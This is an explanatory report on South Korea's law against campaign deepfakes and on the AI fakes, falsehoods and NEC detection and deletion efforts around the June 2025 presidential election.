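# Deepfakes and AI disinformation in South Korea's June 2025 presidential election

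## The 2025 election and the law against campaign deepfakes

South Korea elected Lee Jae-myung president on 3 June 2025, in a snap election held after the Constitutional Court removed Yoon Suk Yeol from office on 4 April. The National Assembly had impeached Yoon on 14 December 2024, eleven days after he declared martial law. Lee Jae-myung, of the liberal Democratic Party, won 49.4 per cent of the vote in a single round. His main opponents were Kim Moon-soo of Yoon's conservative People Power Party (PPP) and Lee Jun-seok of the smaller Reform Party. Kwon Young-guk of the left-wing Democratic Labor Party finished well behind them. Turnout was 79.4 per cent, the highest in a presidential election since 1997 according to *Presidential Election, 3 June 2025*, a country note by International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that supports democracy.

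On 8 April, the National Election Commission (NEC), the independent constitutional body that runs elections and polices campaign rules, published the election calendar. Its notice, *제21대 대선, 선거일 확정에 따른 주요 선거사무일정 안내* (2025), set 22 days for official campaigning, from 12 May to 2 June. This was the first presidential election under a law that forbids realistic AI-made campaign material in the 90 days before a vote. *Deepfakes, real votes* (2026), published in Korea JoongAng Daily, reports that the NEC recorded 10,510 deepfake cases. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing the scope of the law, which forbids much more than deception.

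### From "AI Yoon" to a blanket ban

South Korean parties used deepfakes openly before parliament banned them. In the 2022 presidential campaign, the PPP released "AI Yoon Suk Yeol", a series of videos in which an avatar of its candidate gave cheeky answers to questions people had sent in. Lee Jun-seok, then the PPP's leader, introduced the series, which was popular with voters in their 20s and 30s. The NEC's guidelines for the 2022 elections, which the online legal newspaper 한국법률일보 (Hanguk Beomnyul Ilbo) reported, allowed campaigns to use deepfake video if they labelled it and it contained no falsehoods or defamation.

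Opinion turned with the local elections that June, when some PPP candidates used the avatar to make videos in which Yoon, by then president, appeared to endorse them. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that the NEC could do little because the election law had no penalty for this, but that may be too simple. The Ministry of Government Legislation's *공직선거법*, the official text of the Public Official Election Act, contains an older offence of publishing falsehoods to win or cost someone votes. Since 2015 at the latest, that offence has covered false claims about who supports a candidate, so it seems to apply to a fake presidential endorsement. The NEC lacked a rule against deepfakes as such, which would have applied without proof that the content was false.

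A special committee of the National Assembly took up the question in November 2023. Its members first leaned towards broadly allowing AI-made material but requiring a label, and some thought AI might make campaigns cheaper. Jang Dong-hyeok, a committee member who later became the PPP's leader, objected that fake videos were hard to define in law and that there was wide potential for abuse. His argument helped move the committee to a blanket ban. The difficulty of defining fake videos is a slightly odd reason for a ban, since a ban needs a definition too, and much of the later trouble with the law concerns what that definition covers.

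The bill's subcommittee unanimously approved a compromise that required labels on campaign deepfakes in normal times and banned them entirely from 90 days before an election, as Asia Business Daily reported in *'Deepfake Election Campaign' Ban Law Passes Subcommittee of Political Reform Special Committee*. Lawmakers looked at a 60-day restriction in California when considering the length of the ban. The 90-day figure came from existing election law, which already barred them from publishing reports on their own legislative work for that long before a general election. Nobody seems to have based it on evidence about how long a fake circulates or how long voters remember one.

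The full committee passed the bill on 5 December. "AI Yoon" was still the standard example, and Asia Business Daily used it in the headline *From Next Year's General Election, Deepfakes Like 'AI Yoon Seok-yeol' Banned*. The National Assembly passed the bill on 20 December, and it took effect on 29 January 2024. The law bans campaign deepfakes for the 90 days before an election, but that period had already begun on 11 January for the April 2024 general election, so the ban was shorter than the law intends. In Asia Business Daily's *Ban on Deepfake Election Campaigns from the 29th*, an election official attributed the gap to the start date written into the law.

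### What Article 82-8 forbids

Article 82-8(1) prohibits anyone from making, editing, distributing, screening or posting deepfakes for electioneering from 90 days before election day through election day. The ban covers "virtual" sound, images or video, made with AI or similar technology, that are hard to tell from reality. It applies to ordinary voters as well as candidates and parties, and making a clip violates it even if the maker never posts it.

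The fullest official interpretation of these words is in an appendix to the NEC's *정치관계법 사례예시집* (2026), a casebook of permitted and forbidden conduct. The NEC wrote the casebook for the June 2026 local elections, so it is a guide to how the commission understands the article but weaker evidence of what the commission told campaigns a year earlier.

Under the Act, electioneering means acting to get someone elected or defeated, excluding ordinary party activity and the simple expression of an opinion about an election. The casebook quotes a 2016 Supreme Court ruling that courts should consider the outward act as a voter would see it. They then decide whether it shows an objectively recognisable aim of getting a particular candidate elected or defeated in a particular election, and private motive is not decisive.

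The NEC decides whether content was made with "AI or similar technology" by looking at the tool used. The ban does not cover editing by hand in a program such as Photoshop or Paint, but using the AI functions in professional versions of such programs may bring a picture under it. Article 82-8 can therefore miss a skilled manual forgery even though it covers AI-made clips that are not deceptive. The ban also excludes text, and the NEC treats a screenshot of a chatbot's answer as text.

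The hardest element is "hard to tell from reality". The NEC explained it to Naver, Kakao and other internet companies on 11 April 2025, at a meeting held by KISO, the industry's self-regulatory body. According to KISO's *딥페이크 선거 영상, 조금이라도 오인 가능성 있다면 법 위반* (2025), officials told them that voters must be able to see the difference intuitively, with ordinary common sense, and that material is illegal if there is any possibility of mistaking it for reality. The casebook adds that the test is the first impression, not what close study or background knowledge of deepfakes would reveal.

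The NEC's formula is stricter than the wording of the Act. Under it, a picture breaks the law even if nine in ten viewers would recognise it as artificial, though such a picture is not hard to tell from reality in the ordinary sense. The NEC may have set a low bar partly because it was addressing the companies that would receive deletion requests, and a low bar is easy to apply quickly. A criminal court does not have to adopt the formula. The article's breadth is one reason Open Net Korea has challenged it on free-speech grounds, in a constitutional complaint announced in *Open Net Files a Constitutional Complaint Challenging the Deepfake Prohibition Provisions* (2025).

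The ban applies whether or not the content is false and whether or not the person shown consented. A candidate who makes true statements through his own avatar therefore breaks it. "AI Yoon" would be illegal today in the last three months of a campaign.

### Penalties, and the older offence of lying

Outside the 90 days, Article 82-8(2) permits deepfakes for electioneering if they carry a label, in a form the NEC prescribes, that makes clear they are AI-made. The false-information offence, Article 250, is separate and applies at any time and in any medium. It has a heavier form for deepfakes. The penalties in the Act, as it stood in March 2024, are these:

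| Conduct | Article | Prison | or fine (won) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking the 90-day ban | 255(5) | up to 7 years | 10 to 50 million |
| Falsehood to get a candidate elected | 250(1) | up to 5 years | up to 30 million |
| Falsehood to get a candidate defeated | 250(2) | up to 7 years | 5 to 30 million |
| Falsehood to elect, in an unlabelled deepfake | 250(4) | up to 5 years | up to 50 million |
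| Falsehood to defeat, in an unlabelled deepfake | 250(4) | up to 7 years | 10 to 50 million |
| Missing label outside the 90 days, no falsehood | 261(3) | none | administrative fine, up to 10 million |

Press and reference accounts often omit the lower limit on the fine. International IDEA and Asia Business Daily's *From Next Year's General Election, 'Ban on Deepfake Election Campaigns'* give only the maximum of 50 million won, which International IDEA converts to about US$38,000. The lower limit matters because, under Article 264, a winning candidate forfeits the election if a court fines them 1 million won or more for an offence under the Act in that election. The minimum fine for breaking the deepfake ban is 10 million won, ten times that threshold.

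The heavier form of the false-information offence raises the fines but not the prison terms. It also depends on a breach of the labelling duty, which exists only outside the 90 days before the election, and the NEC's casebook describes it only in that setting. Within the 90 days, a deepfake that contains a lie can therefore break both the ban and the ordinary false-information offence, but the heavier form appears not to apply. Oddly, a flattering AI clip that contains no lie carries up to seven years in prison during that period, while a flattering lie in a newspaper carries up to five.

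As a milder measure, the NEC can also use Article 82-4 to ask whoever posted illegal material, or the operator of the site, to delete it. They must comply without delay and have three days to object. Ignoring a request can bring an administrative fine of up to 3 million won, but a second refusal falls outside the fine provision.

### Four test cases

In April 2025, pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli were a craze in South Korea. The NEC mentioned them on 23 April when it warned that anyone could now make AI images easily and that using them for electioneering could break Article 82-8, Kim Myeong-hun reported in Hanguk Beomnyul Ilbo. The wording of Article 82-8 suggests that a Ghibli-style portrait of a candidate is not illegal in itself, because hardly anyone mistakes a drawing for a photograph. But if a cartoon figure speaks in a candidate's voice, even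 the candidate's real voice, the NEC considers the words, the setting and the figure together, and applies the ban if viewers could take the situation for a real one.

The law is clearer on a realistic video with "made by AI" across the screen, which is illegal during the 90 days. The article's second paragraph requires labels on deepfakes outside that period, which makes sense only if a labelled deepfake is still a deepfake. The NEC's casebook takes the same view. This defeats the objection that a labelled fake can't fool anyone, though the objection has some force under the NEC's own test of possible confusion. South Korea's interior minister went further in April 2026 and called AI election campaigning illegal with or without a label, as reported in Asia Business Daily's *Prime Minister Kim* (2026). That is too broad a summary of the statute, since AI-written text and obvious cartoons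 remain lawful.

The NEC permits deepfakes that only urge people to vote, because encouraging turnout is not in itself electioneering. The clip may not support or oppose any party or candidate, and it loses its protection if it uses posters, printed matter or playback equipment bearing a party's name or a candidate's name or picture. A synthetic newsreader may therefore announce the opening hours of polling stations, but a synthetic candidate doing the same would risk losing that protection.

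The law meets most resistance when it is applied to flattering deepfakes made by a candidate's supporters. In its warning of 23 April, the NEC said it is illegal electioneering to make a fake voice recording or image of a preliminary candidate one favours and post it on social media with words of support. It said the same of a deepfake posted with a call to defeat someone. In both examples, the accompanying words are much of what makes the post electioneering. A supporter who posts a clip without comment has a better argument that it is a simple expression of opinion, though a court would still consider how it looks to voters.

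An NEC official told Korea JoongAng Daily in 2026 that people often complain about interference with posts they made simply as fans. Their irritation is understandable, since politicians may use deepfakes in some ways that their supporters may not. Under the casebook, legislators may use deepfakes in reports on their own work if the reports stop short of electioneering, but a third party who does the same for them is treated as a campaigner. Candidates in party primaries may also use deepfakes through a few approved channels, such as business cards and mailings.

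### The month nobody could have known about

Taken literally, Article 82-8(1) made it a crime from 5 March 2025, 90 days before the 3 June election, to post a realistic AI clip for electioneering, even one with a label. Yet Yoon was then still president, though suspended from his duties, and the Constitutional Court did not rule for another month.

The problem will recur whenever the presidency falls vacant, because South Korea's constitution requires an election within 60 days, and at least the first 30 days of the ban will already have passed. Article 82-8 makes no adjustment for this, although other articles do. Party policy debates normally begin 90 days before a vote, but after a vacancy Article 82-3 starts them in the month after the need for an election becomes certain. Article 137, on party advertising in newspapers, has a similar adjustment.

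A court could treat that silence as deliberate and apply the full 90 days. It seems more likely, though, to hesitate to punish someone for breaking a ban when nobody could have calculated its start date. The electioneering element would also help the defence, because the Supreme Court ties it to a particular election, and on 10 March no June election had been scheduled. A prosecutor might answer that the impeachment trial had made an early election a real possibility and that a clip praising a likely candidate had an obvious purpose.

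The law is clearer for posts that stayed online. In its casebook, the NEC tells people to take down existing deepfakes before the 90 days begin, which was impossible in 2025. But from 4 April, when Yoon was removed from office, anyone could see that an election was coming, and the NEC could ask for the removal of an old clip without seeking to punish anyone for what they did in March. It is less clear whether people are criminally liable for clips they made or shared in March but had withdrawn by the time of Yoon's removal.

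It is unclear how the NEC treated such cases. Kim reports that the commission's special response teams began monitoring on 9 April, five days after the removal. In the deepfake appendix of its 2026 casebook, the commission notes that two neighbouring restrictions start later for by-elections, but it gives no later start date for the ban.

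## The fakes that circulated and what is known of their effect

Fakes of the likely candidates were circulating before anyone knew there would be a June election. On 26 March 2025, nine days before the Constitutional Court removed Yoon, someone posted to a video platform a deepfake of Lee Jae-myung locked in a police cell, according to Asia Business Daily's *Eradicating Deepfake in Presidential Election*. Over the next two months, journalists, fact-checkers and the NEC described about a dozen other pieces in enough detail to discuss. Reporters pick clips that are popular or shocking, so these pieces are not a representative sample, and some of them may not involve AI.

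### Prison cells, a clown suit and a wig

Most of the well-documented AI fakes mocked someone, and prison was the most common theme. *Online disinformation rampant ahead of South Korea election* (Yoda, 2025) describes a widely shared TikTok video of Lee in a clown costume, grinning in jail. Lee's campaign reported 17 people to the police in mid-April, including the clip's creators and conservative YouTubers who had spread it.

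Asia Business Daily's *Election Commission Files First Complaint Over Deepfake Electioneering* reported on 29 May that pictures of Lee and Kim Moon-soo in prison uniform, inside cells, had appeared 35 times on online community boards. The NEC said the pictures were AI-generated and named three YouTube channel operators in a criminal complaint. It gave no viewing figures.

The clown video could not have deceived anyone, but it is harder to say whether a realistic picture of Lee in a cell could, because he was a defendant in several criminal trials that spring. A voter who followed the news at all would still have known that both men were out campaigning. The 35 postings seem to have been ridicule that the law treats as deception, because under the NEC's first-impression test a photorealistic image can break the ban even if nobody believes the event took place.

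The clip with the largest reported audience was a joke in which Yoon appears to pull a wig off Han Dong-hoon, a former PPP leader who sought the party's nomination but never reached the ballot. It had nearly 1.4 million views by mid-April, according to *Deepfakes cast shadow over South Korea's presidential election* (Choi, 2025). Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea's election watchdog introduces AI solution to detect deepfake videos* (2025) mentions a video of Han removing a wig himself, so there may have been two clips, or one article may have described the clip inaccurately. Both articles call the material a deepfake without explaining how anyone established that. Some viewers may have come away believing that Han wears a wig, though few can have thought the incident was real.

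Choi also names Ahn Cheol-soo, another senior PPP politician, as a target but does not describe any clip of him. Fakes mocking Hong Joon-pyo, the former mayor of Daegu and a rival for the PPP nomination, also spread on large community sites. The PPP's contenders were frequent targets, but nobody has published a count showing whether they or Lee were targeted more often.

The strongest proof of AI use concerns a video of Yoon, who was not a candidate. On 4 April, the day the court upheld his impeachment, a TikTok video showed him and his wife, Kim Keon-hee, crying during the ruling. Lead Stories' *Image Of Former President Yoon Suk Yeol Crying With First Lady* (2025) found the watermark of Kling AI 1.6, a Chinese video generator, on the footage. Yoon had actually watched the ruling from his official residence. The scene was plausible enough that it could have fooled a viewer who missed the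 watermark, but the caption congratulated Yoon on his dismissal, which suggests that the person who posted it meant it as a joke. A second version showed the couple in orange prison uniforms. Lead Stories traced that image to a political humour board, where a user had described the prompt used to make it.

Yoda instead suggests a financial motive for the sobbing videos. Public interest in Yoon fell after his removal, and YouTubers used such videos to keep viewers, who pay them through the platform's tipping system. Some YouTubers earned as much as 150 million won a month. If that is right, some of these fakes were made to hold an audience and had no particular electoral purpose.

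### Clips that could pass for real events

The fake clip of Lee abusing his wife, Kim Hea Kyung, is probably the most often cited fake from this election and among the least documented. In April 2025, Lee's campaign promised a strict response after receiving a report that people were making and distributing the deepfake, according to Asia Business Daily's *Fake Videos Created with 'Deepfake' Related to Presidential Election Prohibited*. A month later, Asia Business Daily wrote only of an attempt to distribute deepfakes related to Kim. By February 2026, Korea JoongAng Daily's *Authorities vow 'strict punishment' for the creation, spread of AI deepfake videos* was citing the clip as an example of how Lee "became a target".

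None of these accounts includes a platform name, a view count or a report of a technical examination. The claim that AI made the clip comes only from the campaign and whoever alerted it. The video may have circulated widely in private chats or hardly at all.

The fake would still have been believable, because a real recording exists of Lee swearing at his sister-in-law. Someone took that recording out of context and cut it into a ten-second loop with a sarcastic caption about the dignity of the president. Asia Business Daily reports that the loop drew millions of views on TikTok before spreading to YouTube and Instagram. The fake's audience is much less well documented.

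The video of Kim Moon-soo in tears may be genuine. The 80-second clip appeared on X in May and shows him at a service at Sarang Jeil Church, weeping over the absence of its pastor, Jeon Kwang-hoon, a leader of far-right rallies whom police arrested in 2020. Kim's campaign called it fake news. When Lee raised the tears in the televised debate of 23 May, Kim asked, "What tears are you talking about?"

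The Democratic Party answered the next day with a 2019 video from Kim's own YouTube channel. Asia Business Daily's *"There Is a Video of Tears" vs "Election Fraud Lies"* reports that Kim appears emotional in the video and says the pastor must never be taken away. His words differ from those in the clip on X, so the 2019 video does not prove that the clip is genuine. But it does make real footage a likely source, and nobody has produced evidence of AI. The episode also shows a harm of deepfakes that a count of fakes would miss, which researchers call the liar's dividend. Once voters know that video is easy to forge, a politician can more plausibly dismiss an embarrassing recording.

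PPP lawmaker Park Soo-young made one of the clearest attempts to pass off an AI picture as a photograph. Under his own name, he posted an image of Ji Gwi-yeon, the judge in Yoon's insurrection trial, eating grilled pork with companions. Viewers had no obvious reason to doubt it. According to Korean press reports collected in OECD's *Politician Accused of Deepfake Misinformation in Election Campaign* (2025), ChatGPT made the image, and Park presented it as an original photo and later deleted it. The Democratic Party filed a criminal complaint on 22 May. The OECD entry's AI-written summary mentions an alleged aim of damaging the judge's reputation.

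Other fakes drew on older stories about Lee. The news agency AFP debunked an AI video that purported to show him faking a hunger strike, according to eNCA's *AI disinfo tests South Korean laws ahead of local elections*. Lee had gone on hunger strike in 2023. AFP also debunked pictures of him bowing to a statue of Mao Zedong and wearing a face mask with the Chinese flag on it, as The Freeman's *South Korea election hit by misinformation* (2025) reported the day before the vote. These pictures fed a long-standing conservative claim that liberal politicians answer to Beijing, and they could deceive people, especially those who already believed it. International IDEA calls such pictures "manipulated images", a term that covers both AI generation and ordinary editing, so they are weak evidence about AI in particular.

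### Borrowed newsreaders and fake headlines

A fake can also gain credibility by imitating a news programme. The NEC's complaint of 29 May covered ten videos in which AI-generated female announcers presented items in the style of a news bulletin. The videos ran on YouTube channels with many subscribers, and the NEC said they were meant to promote some candidates or damage others. It did not publish the scripts or view counts.

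It is impossible to tell how misleading the videos were without their scripts. If a synthetic presenter reads out true sentences, viewers are wrong about who is speaking and whether a newsroom has checked the claims, but not necessarily about the candidate. That is still deception, and it is more believable than the prison pictures because a woman reading the news looks ordinary.

Fake headlines were even easier to produce. Yoda describes a website that lets anyone use AI to generate screens resembling breaking news from real outlets. In April 2025 it was the source of false reports that someone had attacked Lee at home and that Yoon's impeachment was invalid. The first was plausible enough, since Lee later campaigned in a bulletproof vest because of threats against him. Running the site is not in itself illegal, but users may face defamation charges over what they make with it. AFP also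 found false news reports that Donald Trump had endorsed a long-shot candidate. AI saves some labour in making such fakes, but people could have made them without it ten years ago, using a logo and a red banner.

### Falsehoods that needed no AI

Several of the campaign's other falsehoods are better documented than the deepfakes because they ended in court. On 7 May, the YouTube channel of Jeon Han-gil, a former history teacher popular on the right, posted a 30-second video claiming that Lee would reserve 30 per cent of public jobs for sexual minorities. The footage was genuine and came from a 2017 event at which Lee, then mayor of Seongnam, talked about hiring more women. Lee does seem to have said "sexual minorities", but a Democratic Party lawyer explained that he had meant women, as a social minority.

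The party filed a complaint, and Jeon replied that an employee had uploaded the video and that it quoted Lee accurately. In November 2025 the police cleared Jeon and referred only the employee to prosecutors (Park, 2025, *Police Decide Not to Refer Jeon Han-gil*). A deepfake detector would not have caught the video, because the picture and voice were real and only the meaning was wrong.

Lee Soo-jung, a criminal profiler and local PPP chair, wrote on Facebook during the campaign that both of Lee Jae-myung's sons had escaped military service. Both had served in the air force and left as sergeants. She deleted the post five or ten minutes later, after an aide checked the claim. On 5 February 2026 the Suwon District Court fined her 3 million won, less than the 5 million prosecutors had sought, according to *Posting False Election Claims on Social Media*, a post on the legal blog Korean Law Demystified!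 The court held that she had the time and ability to check the claim first, and that accepting the risk of spreading a falsehood was enough to make her guilty. She said she would appeal.

False polls showed Kim ahead of Lee. A graphic on Facebook in mid-May gave Kim the lead in figures supposedly published on 13 May. *Old polling data misrepresented as recent South Korean presidential election survey* (2025) found that the figures came from January and February surveys and that someone had removed the dates. On the morning of the election, a 72-year-old Kim supporter sent a message to a KakaoTalk group of about 502 people, urging them to vote and claiming that Kim led by 43 per cent to 39, when published polls had shown Lee in front.

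The man told investigators that people might stay at home if they thought Kim was losing. He argued that he had only forwarded a forecast from an acquaintance, but the message cited a poll of 1 June, and the court treated it as a poll result. The local election commission warned him, and about an hour and a half after posting the message he asked the group to delete it. The Seoul Western District Court fined him 2.5 million won in May 2026, according to Financial News' *'Kim Moon-soo Will Beat Lee Jae-myung'* (2026). The case is unusual because he described how a falsehood was meant to change votes, by raising turnout on one side.

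The Democratic Party presented the American investor Jim Rogers as a supporter of Lee, but Rogers reportedly denied this and called the statement a fraud. *Major parties trade election-eve blows over fraud, troll farm allegations* (2025) quotes a party spokesperson blaming a mix-up over the wording, while an organiser insisted that Rogers did support Lee. The party may have made a mistake rather than lied.

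Claims of rigged voting, based on old photographs and unsupported assertions, did more visible harm than any deepfake in this election. One widely shared post said that foreigners could vote from abroad if they had an email address. In fact, overseas voting was open only to registered South Korean nationals, of whom there were about 258,000. After Yoon's impeachment, right-wing YouTubers said that US forces had arrested 99 Chinese spies at the NEC and flown them to Okinawa. The Standard's *How anti China disinformation shaped South Koreas year of crisis*, an AFP investigation, traced the accompanying photographs to the 2016 detention of Chinese fishermen. Yoon's lawyer nevertheless raised the story before the Constitutional Court. Yoon had repeated claims of vote hacking when he sent hundreds of armed troops to the NEC during his attempt to impose martial law.

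AI appeared in these conspiracy theories as a subject rather than a tool. A video of dozens of social media dashboards on one screen circulated as proof of a Chinese "AI bot farm". AFP found that the video showed a software developer demonstrating an AI agent.

### What anyone has measured

No published study appears to have measured whether deepfakes changed votes in this election, or what share of voters saw one. The existing Korean research is on related questions. In a 2025 survey cited by eNCA, 75 per cent of South Koreans thought AI-generated content could sway an election, and nearly 80 per cent wanted stronger efforts to detect and punish it. The survey is useful evidence of support for the law, but it doesn't show that deepfakes persuaded voters, since people can be quite wrong about what influences others.

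*AI 생성 이미지·영상 인식조사* (2026), a survey by the polling company Hankook Research (한국리서치), found that 73 per cent of people in their twenties believed they could tell AI images and video from real ones, but that all generations were confused when judging them. This casts doubt on the idea that only older people are at risk, although the survey dates from eight months after the vote and did not test clips from the campaign.

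*Effects of Disinformation Using Deepfake*, an earlier Korean experiment by Hwang, Ryu and Jeong, compared disinformation messages with and without a deepfake video. Participants in each group received one of three kinds of preparation: general teaching about disinformation, teaching about deepfakes in particular, or none. Such an experiment can show whether video makes a lie more persuasive in a controlled setting, but not how many voters encountered such a lie in May 2025 or whether the impression lasted until they voted.

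South Korea has no study comparable to *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, in which Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025) ran a detector over 187,778 posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit and classed 5.9 per cent of election-related images as deepfakes. Most were harmless or had nothing to do with politics, and the harmful ones drew 0.1 per cent of all views on X. Realistic fabrications were less common but attracted more engagement. The Korean examples look broadly similar, with a lot of mockery and a few serious forgeries, but they come from a handful of press reports, which is too little evidence to confirm the proportions.

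The Canadian figures do not apply easily to South Korea either, because much of the Korean material moved through YouTube, TikTok, community boards and KakaoTalk. An NEC official told Korea JoongAng Daily in 2026 that the commission has trouble identifying content in closed group chats. Outside researchers presumably have at least as much trouble, so any estimate of how far fakes spread there is largely a guess.

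Individual cases can't show whether the fakes changed votes. The wig clip's 1.4 million views can't be counted as 1.4 million voters, because one person can watch it several times and some viewers are too young to vote or live abroad. Voters who did see it may already have disliked Han. Even a viewer who changed sides afterwards had also lived through an impeachment, a party primary and weeks of news, and nobody can observe how that person would have voted without the clip.

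The election result doesn't show what effect the fakes had. Lee Jae-myung was a frequent target and won, but he might have won by more without them, or they might have rallied his supporters. In Lee Soo-jung's case, the court found no clear evidence that the post had significantly affected the outcome and counted this in her favour at sentencing. But the judges were assessing the seriousness of one offence, and a post that was online for ten minutes is weak evidence of the effect of a video that stayed up for weeks.

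## How many deepfakes were found, and how 2025 compares with 2024

The NEC's total of 10,510 for the 2025 election counts deletion requests, so it reflects what officials came across and objected to. It is hundreds of times larger than the number of fakes that anyone has described in detail.

### From a post to a deletion request

The NEC ran full-scale monitoring from 9 April 2025 until election day. A special response team on false information and slander worked with "cyber fair election support teams" at the 17 provincial and metropolitan commissions. Asia Business Daily's *Eradicating Deepfake in Presidential Election* puts the combined workforce at about 500. The teams searched mainly large online communities and looked first for false videos that could affect the presidential candidates.

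Kim Myeong-hun reports that the commission checked suspicious posts in up to three steps. A monitor first watched or listened to the post. If the monitor couldn't tell whether it was artificial, staff ran it through detection software, and AI experts made the judgement in the third step. A crude fake could presumably go from the first step straight to a deletion request.

The main detection program was Aegis, which the National Forensic Service developed with the Korea Electronics Technology Institute. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that the developers designed it to detect face-swaps, cloned voices and the output of diffusion models, and that the NEC checked its results against those of other detection models. Diffusion models learn to turn random noise into a picture step by step. Their images are harder to detect than those from older generators, called generative adversarial networks, which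 often leave visible distortions.

A forensic service official said the developers were also equipping Aegis to analyse whether someone had made a clip with malicious intent. It is hard to see how software could determine intent from a file. Aegis also can't determine whether a clip breaks the law, because an AI-made clip may not look real to voters or may not be electioneering.

In July 2025 the interior ministry and the forensic service published results for an "AI Deepfake Analysis Model". They did not call it Aegis, but the same laboratory had finished it that April and shared it with the NEC during the campaign, so it is probably the same program or a closely related one. According to Financial News' *AI to Block Deepfakes* (2025), its developers trained it on about 690,000 videos and 1.62 million audio files. It estimates the probability that a file is synthetic and how the signs of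 manipulation change over time. It can also examine single features, such as the eyes or mouth, and handle files degraded by repeated uploading.

According to Ahn (2026), in *Over 10,000 'AI·deepfake illegal election materials' proliferated during the presidential election*, the ministry reported in March 2026 that the program was about 92 per cent accurate. Its usefulness depends on how many of the clips staff give it are fake. Suppose it is right 92 per cent of the time on both real and fake clips. If half of 1,000 clips are fake, it flags 460 fakes and 40 genuine clips, which is a good result. If only 50 are fake, it flags 46 fakes and 76 genuine clips, so most of the clips it flags are genuine. The NEC sent it the clips that people found difficult, and it may have been less accurate on those than in the ministry's test. The expert review was therefore an important safeguard.

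*Deepfakes Tracked by AI* (Asia Business Daily, 2025) reports that the forensic service analysed only 60 pieces of evidence in 15 cases for the police and other investigators in May and June 2025. Thirteen cases concerned presidential candidates and two were digital sex crimes. In one election case, a video made a candidate appear to say something they had not said, and analysts identified it from small discrepancies in the voice. These were full forensic examinations, separate from the screening of posts for the NEC. The ministry also said the model had "contributed" to the detection and deletion of more than 10,000 illegal posts, but did not say how many the software had examined.

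The NEC cannot delete posts itself, so when officials decided that a post broke the law, they asked the platform or site operator to remove it. Asia Business Daily reported that the NEC had asked companies at the KISO meeting to comply with such requests, including the operators of community sites such as Ppomppu and SLR Club. An operator can challenge a request in court, as one did in the case that led to the Supreme Court's *2023두39601 정보 삭제 요청 처분 취소* (2025), but most posts in the total were presumably counted on the NEC's judgement alone.

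The total also appears to count copies separately. Asia Business Daily reported that the NEC counted the prison pictures by posting in its criminal complaint of 29 May. If each posting led to its own deletion request, that one group of pictures accounts for 35 of the 10,510. The NEC has not published the number of distinct fakes, which could be far smaller than the total. The total is also not a count of false claims, since the ban covers true content too.

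### The totals for three elections

For the 2024 general election, some reports give 387 deepfakes and others 388. The count of 387 covers the period from 29 January, when the ban took effect, to 9 April, the day before the vote. Asia Business Daily's *Illegal Election Campaigns Rampant Online* (2024) divides these into 384 deletion requests, two requests to comply with the law and one warning. The extra case probably dates from election day. Korea JoongAng Daily describes all 388 as deletion requests, which is slightly wrong but does not affect the comparison with 2025.

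| | April 2024 general election | June 2025 presidential election | June 2026 local elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion requests for deepfakes | 384 by 9 April | 10,510 | 10,319 by 27 May |
| Period used for the daily rate | 29 January to 9 April (72 days) | 9 April to 3 June (56 days) | 5 March to 27 May (84 days) |
| Average per day | 5.3 | 188 | 123 |
| NEC warnings | 1 by 9 April | no figure reported | 32 by 20 May |
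| NEC criminal complaints | none | 1, against three people | 2 by 20 May |

The total rose about 27-fold from 2024 to 2025, and the daily rate rose about 35-fold. The daily comparison is less certain because the NEC may have included requests from before its special team started on 9 April. If the 2025 total covers the whole ban period, from 5 March, the average was about 115 a day, about 22 times the 2024 rate.

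The rate also changed during the 2024 campaign. The NEC had found 129 deepfakes by 16 February, The Korea Herald reported, or almost seven a day. Over the next 53 days, to 9 April, it found 258, or about five a day. The early figure may partly reflect deepfakes that were already online when the ban began, since one might otherwise expect more as the vote approached.

In 2026 the rate rose as the vote approached. The NEC had made 8,832 requests by 20 May, according to Korea JoongAng Daily, and 10,319 by 27 May, according to DigitalToday and Asia Business Daily's *Surge in Election Campaign 'Deepfake Posts' Violations* (2026). That is about 212 a day in the second-to-last week of campaigning. The press does not seem to have reported a final total for 2026, but at that pace it would have been about 11,800. The 2026 average in the table starts from the first day of the 90-day ban. The NEC's team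 had been working since December 2025, so the total may include some earlier posts that lacked a label.

Very few cases went beyond a deletion request. The NEC filed its first complaint against makers or distributors of deepfakes under the new law on 29 May 2025. By 20 May 2026, it had filed two more for the local elections, requested one investigation and issued 32 warnings, compared with 8,832 deletion requests.

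Later reports disagree about which case came first. MLex's *First enforcement of election law on AI deepfakes reported in South Korea* (2025) cites the fines of 5 million won each that a local commission imposed on two people in December 2025. Korea JoongAng Daily cites a February 2026 complaint against a would-be district mayor who had posted a fake news report about himself. The fines may have been the first under the administrative rules, but the February complaint came more than eight months after the one against the three YouTube operators.

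### The fake "confession" of 2024

The best-known "deepfake" of the 2024 campaign was probably not made with AI. In a video titled "President Yoon Suk Yeol's Confession Speech", Yoon appeared to call his own government incompetent and corrupt. The PPP filed a criminal complaint, the police conducted a search to find out who posted the video, and the Korea Communications Standards Commission decided to block it. Asia Business Daily's *Police Launch Forced Investigation into 'SNS President Deepfake Video'* (2024) calls the video a deepfake in its headline but describes it as a montage of Yoon's past television speeches.

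Someone could make such a montage with ordinary editing software, and the deepfake ban does not cover hand editing under the NEC's later guidance. The police were investigating possible defamation and breaches of the election law. It is not known whether the NEC counted the video in its total of 388. If it applied the law as it now explains it, the total should exclude this video, the most famous case of that election.

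### Why the total rose

The ban's late start in 2024 explains almost none of the increase. It was in force for 73 days that year instead of 91, counting election day. At the same daily rate, there would have been about 484 cases in 91 days, less than a twentieth of the 2025 total. The NEC's intensive monitoring in 2025 was also shorter, at 56 days.

Better tools are a more likely cause. According to Choi, by April 2025 anyone could make a realistic campaign-style deepfake in under two minutes with publicly available programs. The Ghibli craze that month suggests many ordinary people were trying AI image tools. Nobody has an independent count of how many political fakes South Koreans made in either year, so the size of this effect is unknown.

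The NEC also searched intensively in 2025, with about 500 monitors. The 10,510 requests average only about 21 per monitor over eight weeks, a workload people could manage without much help from software. Aegis may have added some difficult cases, but it seems unlikely to have produced most of the increase, because the NEC used it only when human reviewers were unsure.

The commission was already monitoring online posts in 2024, and during that campaign it made 72,964 requests to delete illegal posts other than deepfakes, including 700 on the day before the vote. Most illegal posts in recent elections concerned opinion polls, which staff can find by searching for a few words, but a fake video may have no useful text attached, so someone has to watch it. Extra staff could therefore increase the number of deepfakes found much more than the number of illegal poll reports found.

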